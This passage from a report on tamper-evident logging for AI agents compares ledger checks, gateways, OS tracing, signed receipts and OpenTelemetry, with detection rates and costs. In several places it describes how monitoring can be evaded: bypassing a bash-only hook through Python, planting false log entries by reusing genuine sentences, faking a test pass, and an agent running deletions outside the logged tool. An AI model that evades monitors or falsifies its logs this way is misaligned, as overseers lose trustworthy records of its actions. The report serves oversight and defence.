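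*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes three recorders outside the agent: a wrapper around each tool, a hook that logs shell commands before they run, and a program that watches for changes to files. A script compares their logs with the agent's account and scores the agreement from 0 to 1. The agent can read these logs but can't change them. The paper states that the agent can't disable the shell hook, but the hook works only in the bash shell, so an agent could probably avoid it by starting a command from a Python program.

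Dai and colleagues have the best evidence that comparing agents' logs with an independent record works. They kept a ledger of every message between the scaffolding and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They then altered 66 agents' logs by removing, changing or inventing one item in each. They compared the logs with the ledger, using rules fixed before the runs, and found 64 of the 66 alterations. On 84 unaltered logs, the check for invented or changed items raised no alarms, while the check for omissions correctly flagged 15 because SWE-agent's logs were missing replies.

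Reading the logs carefully was much less effective. On a separate set of 115 altered and 115 original logs, without access to the ledger, the results were:

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Original logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Stronger models might do better, but no reader can find a cleanly removed entry if the rest of the log still makes sense.

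Dai and colleagues also gave a model their rules and ledger and asked it to add false entries that the comparison would miss. The comparison caught all 65 attempts that used newly written text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same log, because it checked only whether the text had ever occurred. A stricter version, which let each genuine sentence match only once, caught all 50 attempts in the next round but wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered logs from one program.

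In the hardest case, the scaffolding changed the result of a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the log. The record of the model's messages contained the same false result, as happened with the false outputs in the attack on Hugging Face. But the operating system had recorded the test's exit code, a number that a program returns to indicate success or failure. The exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

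The tests covered 14 coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, and the researchers assumed that whoever kept the ledger was honest. For 84 runs, they could check this assumption by retrieving the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. An organisation can make the same check only if the provider still has the copies.

Two records can also miss the same event. Suppose the invented company's deletion tool fails to log 1% of deletions and the database fails to log 2%, for unrelated reasons. The share missing from both is:

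0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or 2 in 10,000

This is within the company's limit of 7 in 10,000. If one power cut caused the failures in both logs, up to 100 in 10,000 could be missing from both, and comparing the logs would not reveal them. The two recorders should therefore have separate servers, credentials and administrators.

### Checking what an agent tells the user

Receipts can also help detect false statements an agent makes to a user. Basu built a program that compares an agent's statements with its receipts and tested it on 1,800 constructed responses, two-thirds of them with a planted error. It caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts.

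Maxwell tested a similar check on 60 live responses. It caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 legitimate ones. That many false alarms would be tolerable if a flag only prompted a second look at the receipt, but users would probably switch the check off if it blocked responses.

### Measured costs

| System | Measured cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Nian and colleagues | 8.3 milliseconds (median) to check an action before it runs and keep tamper-evident records | The agent's actions pass through the check |
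| Bindschaedler and colleagues | About 48 microseconds (median) and 512 bytes per event | Every action reaches the recorder |
| Basu | Under 15 milliseconds per response | The operator is honest |
| Maxwell | About 18 milliseconds (median) to check a response | The agent can't bypass the gateway or read the key |
| Zheng and colleagues | 2.9% more running time on average | Actions stay close to the agent in time and origin |
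| Bao and colleagues | 4.5% to 8.0% more running time | Labels spread correctly |
| Dai and colleagues | A ledger at least 1.08 times the size of the logs it checks | Nobody can write to the ledger or bypass it |

The figures measure different things, so they don't show which system adds the least overhead. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe their 48 microseconds as added time, but ordinary logging took 20 microseconds in the same test, so the protection itself added about 28. One event in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the program had to finish a batch and sign it. Their test used mostly synthetic events, with only 38 from real agents. Zheng and colleagues and Bao and colleagues each timed only three coding tasks.

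Even so, none of these drawbacks justifies leaving the deletion of customer records unprotected. The company will probably spend more effort on keeping the recorders separate and dealing with mismatches than on the computation.

### OpenTelemetry as a shared format

Records are much easier to compare if they use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents provide shared names. If the agent program, the gateway and the database tool all use them and pass on the same trace identifier, a script can match their entries without a separate translation for each system.

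The OpenTelemetry conventions don't protect a record's integrity. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that monitoring tools based on OpenTelemetry assume that the operator is cooperative and that logs can be changed. Someone with access to the log store can edit or delete an entry, and the remaining data will still follow the format.

A company can combine the format with a protected log. Maxwell's gateway adds the hash of each signed receipt to the OpenTelemetry trace. An investigator can search the trace for the deletion, find the receipt by its hash and check the signature. If someone removes the entry from the trace, the gateway's own log still contains the receipt.

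### A technique for each failure

The hypothetical company could have its deletion tool sign each log entry with a key kept on a server that agents can't reach. A different administrator could manage the database's account log. A script would compare the two logs every day, and an auditor would receive their latest hashes every hour. If an agent bypassed the tool and ran its own command at 10:42, the account log would show 600 deleted rows with no matching entry in the tool's log.

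| Technique | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Edited, removed or reordered entries in the middle of a log | Someone cuts off the end or rebuilds the chain |
| Latest hash with an outside witness | Rebuilt chains and missing final entries | Changes before the next copy |
| Signature with a key that agents can't use | Forged entries | The signer records something false |
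| Merkle tree | Slow checks of single entries, and needless disclosure of the others | The log is incomplete |
| Write-once storage | Deletion of entries after logging | Nobody logs the event |
| Gateway | Tool calls that the agent's own log omits or misreports | The agent takes another route |
| Operating-system tracing | Shell commands, delayed scripts and some false tool outputs | The effect occurs inside a remote service |
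| Signed receipt from the receiving tool | Records that the agent's operator could alter | The tool issues no receipt or colludes with the operator |
| Comparison of two independent records | Omitted and invented entries | Both records miss the event |
| OpenTelemetry conventions | Records that investigators can't match across systems | Someone edits the records |
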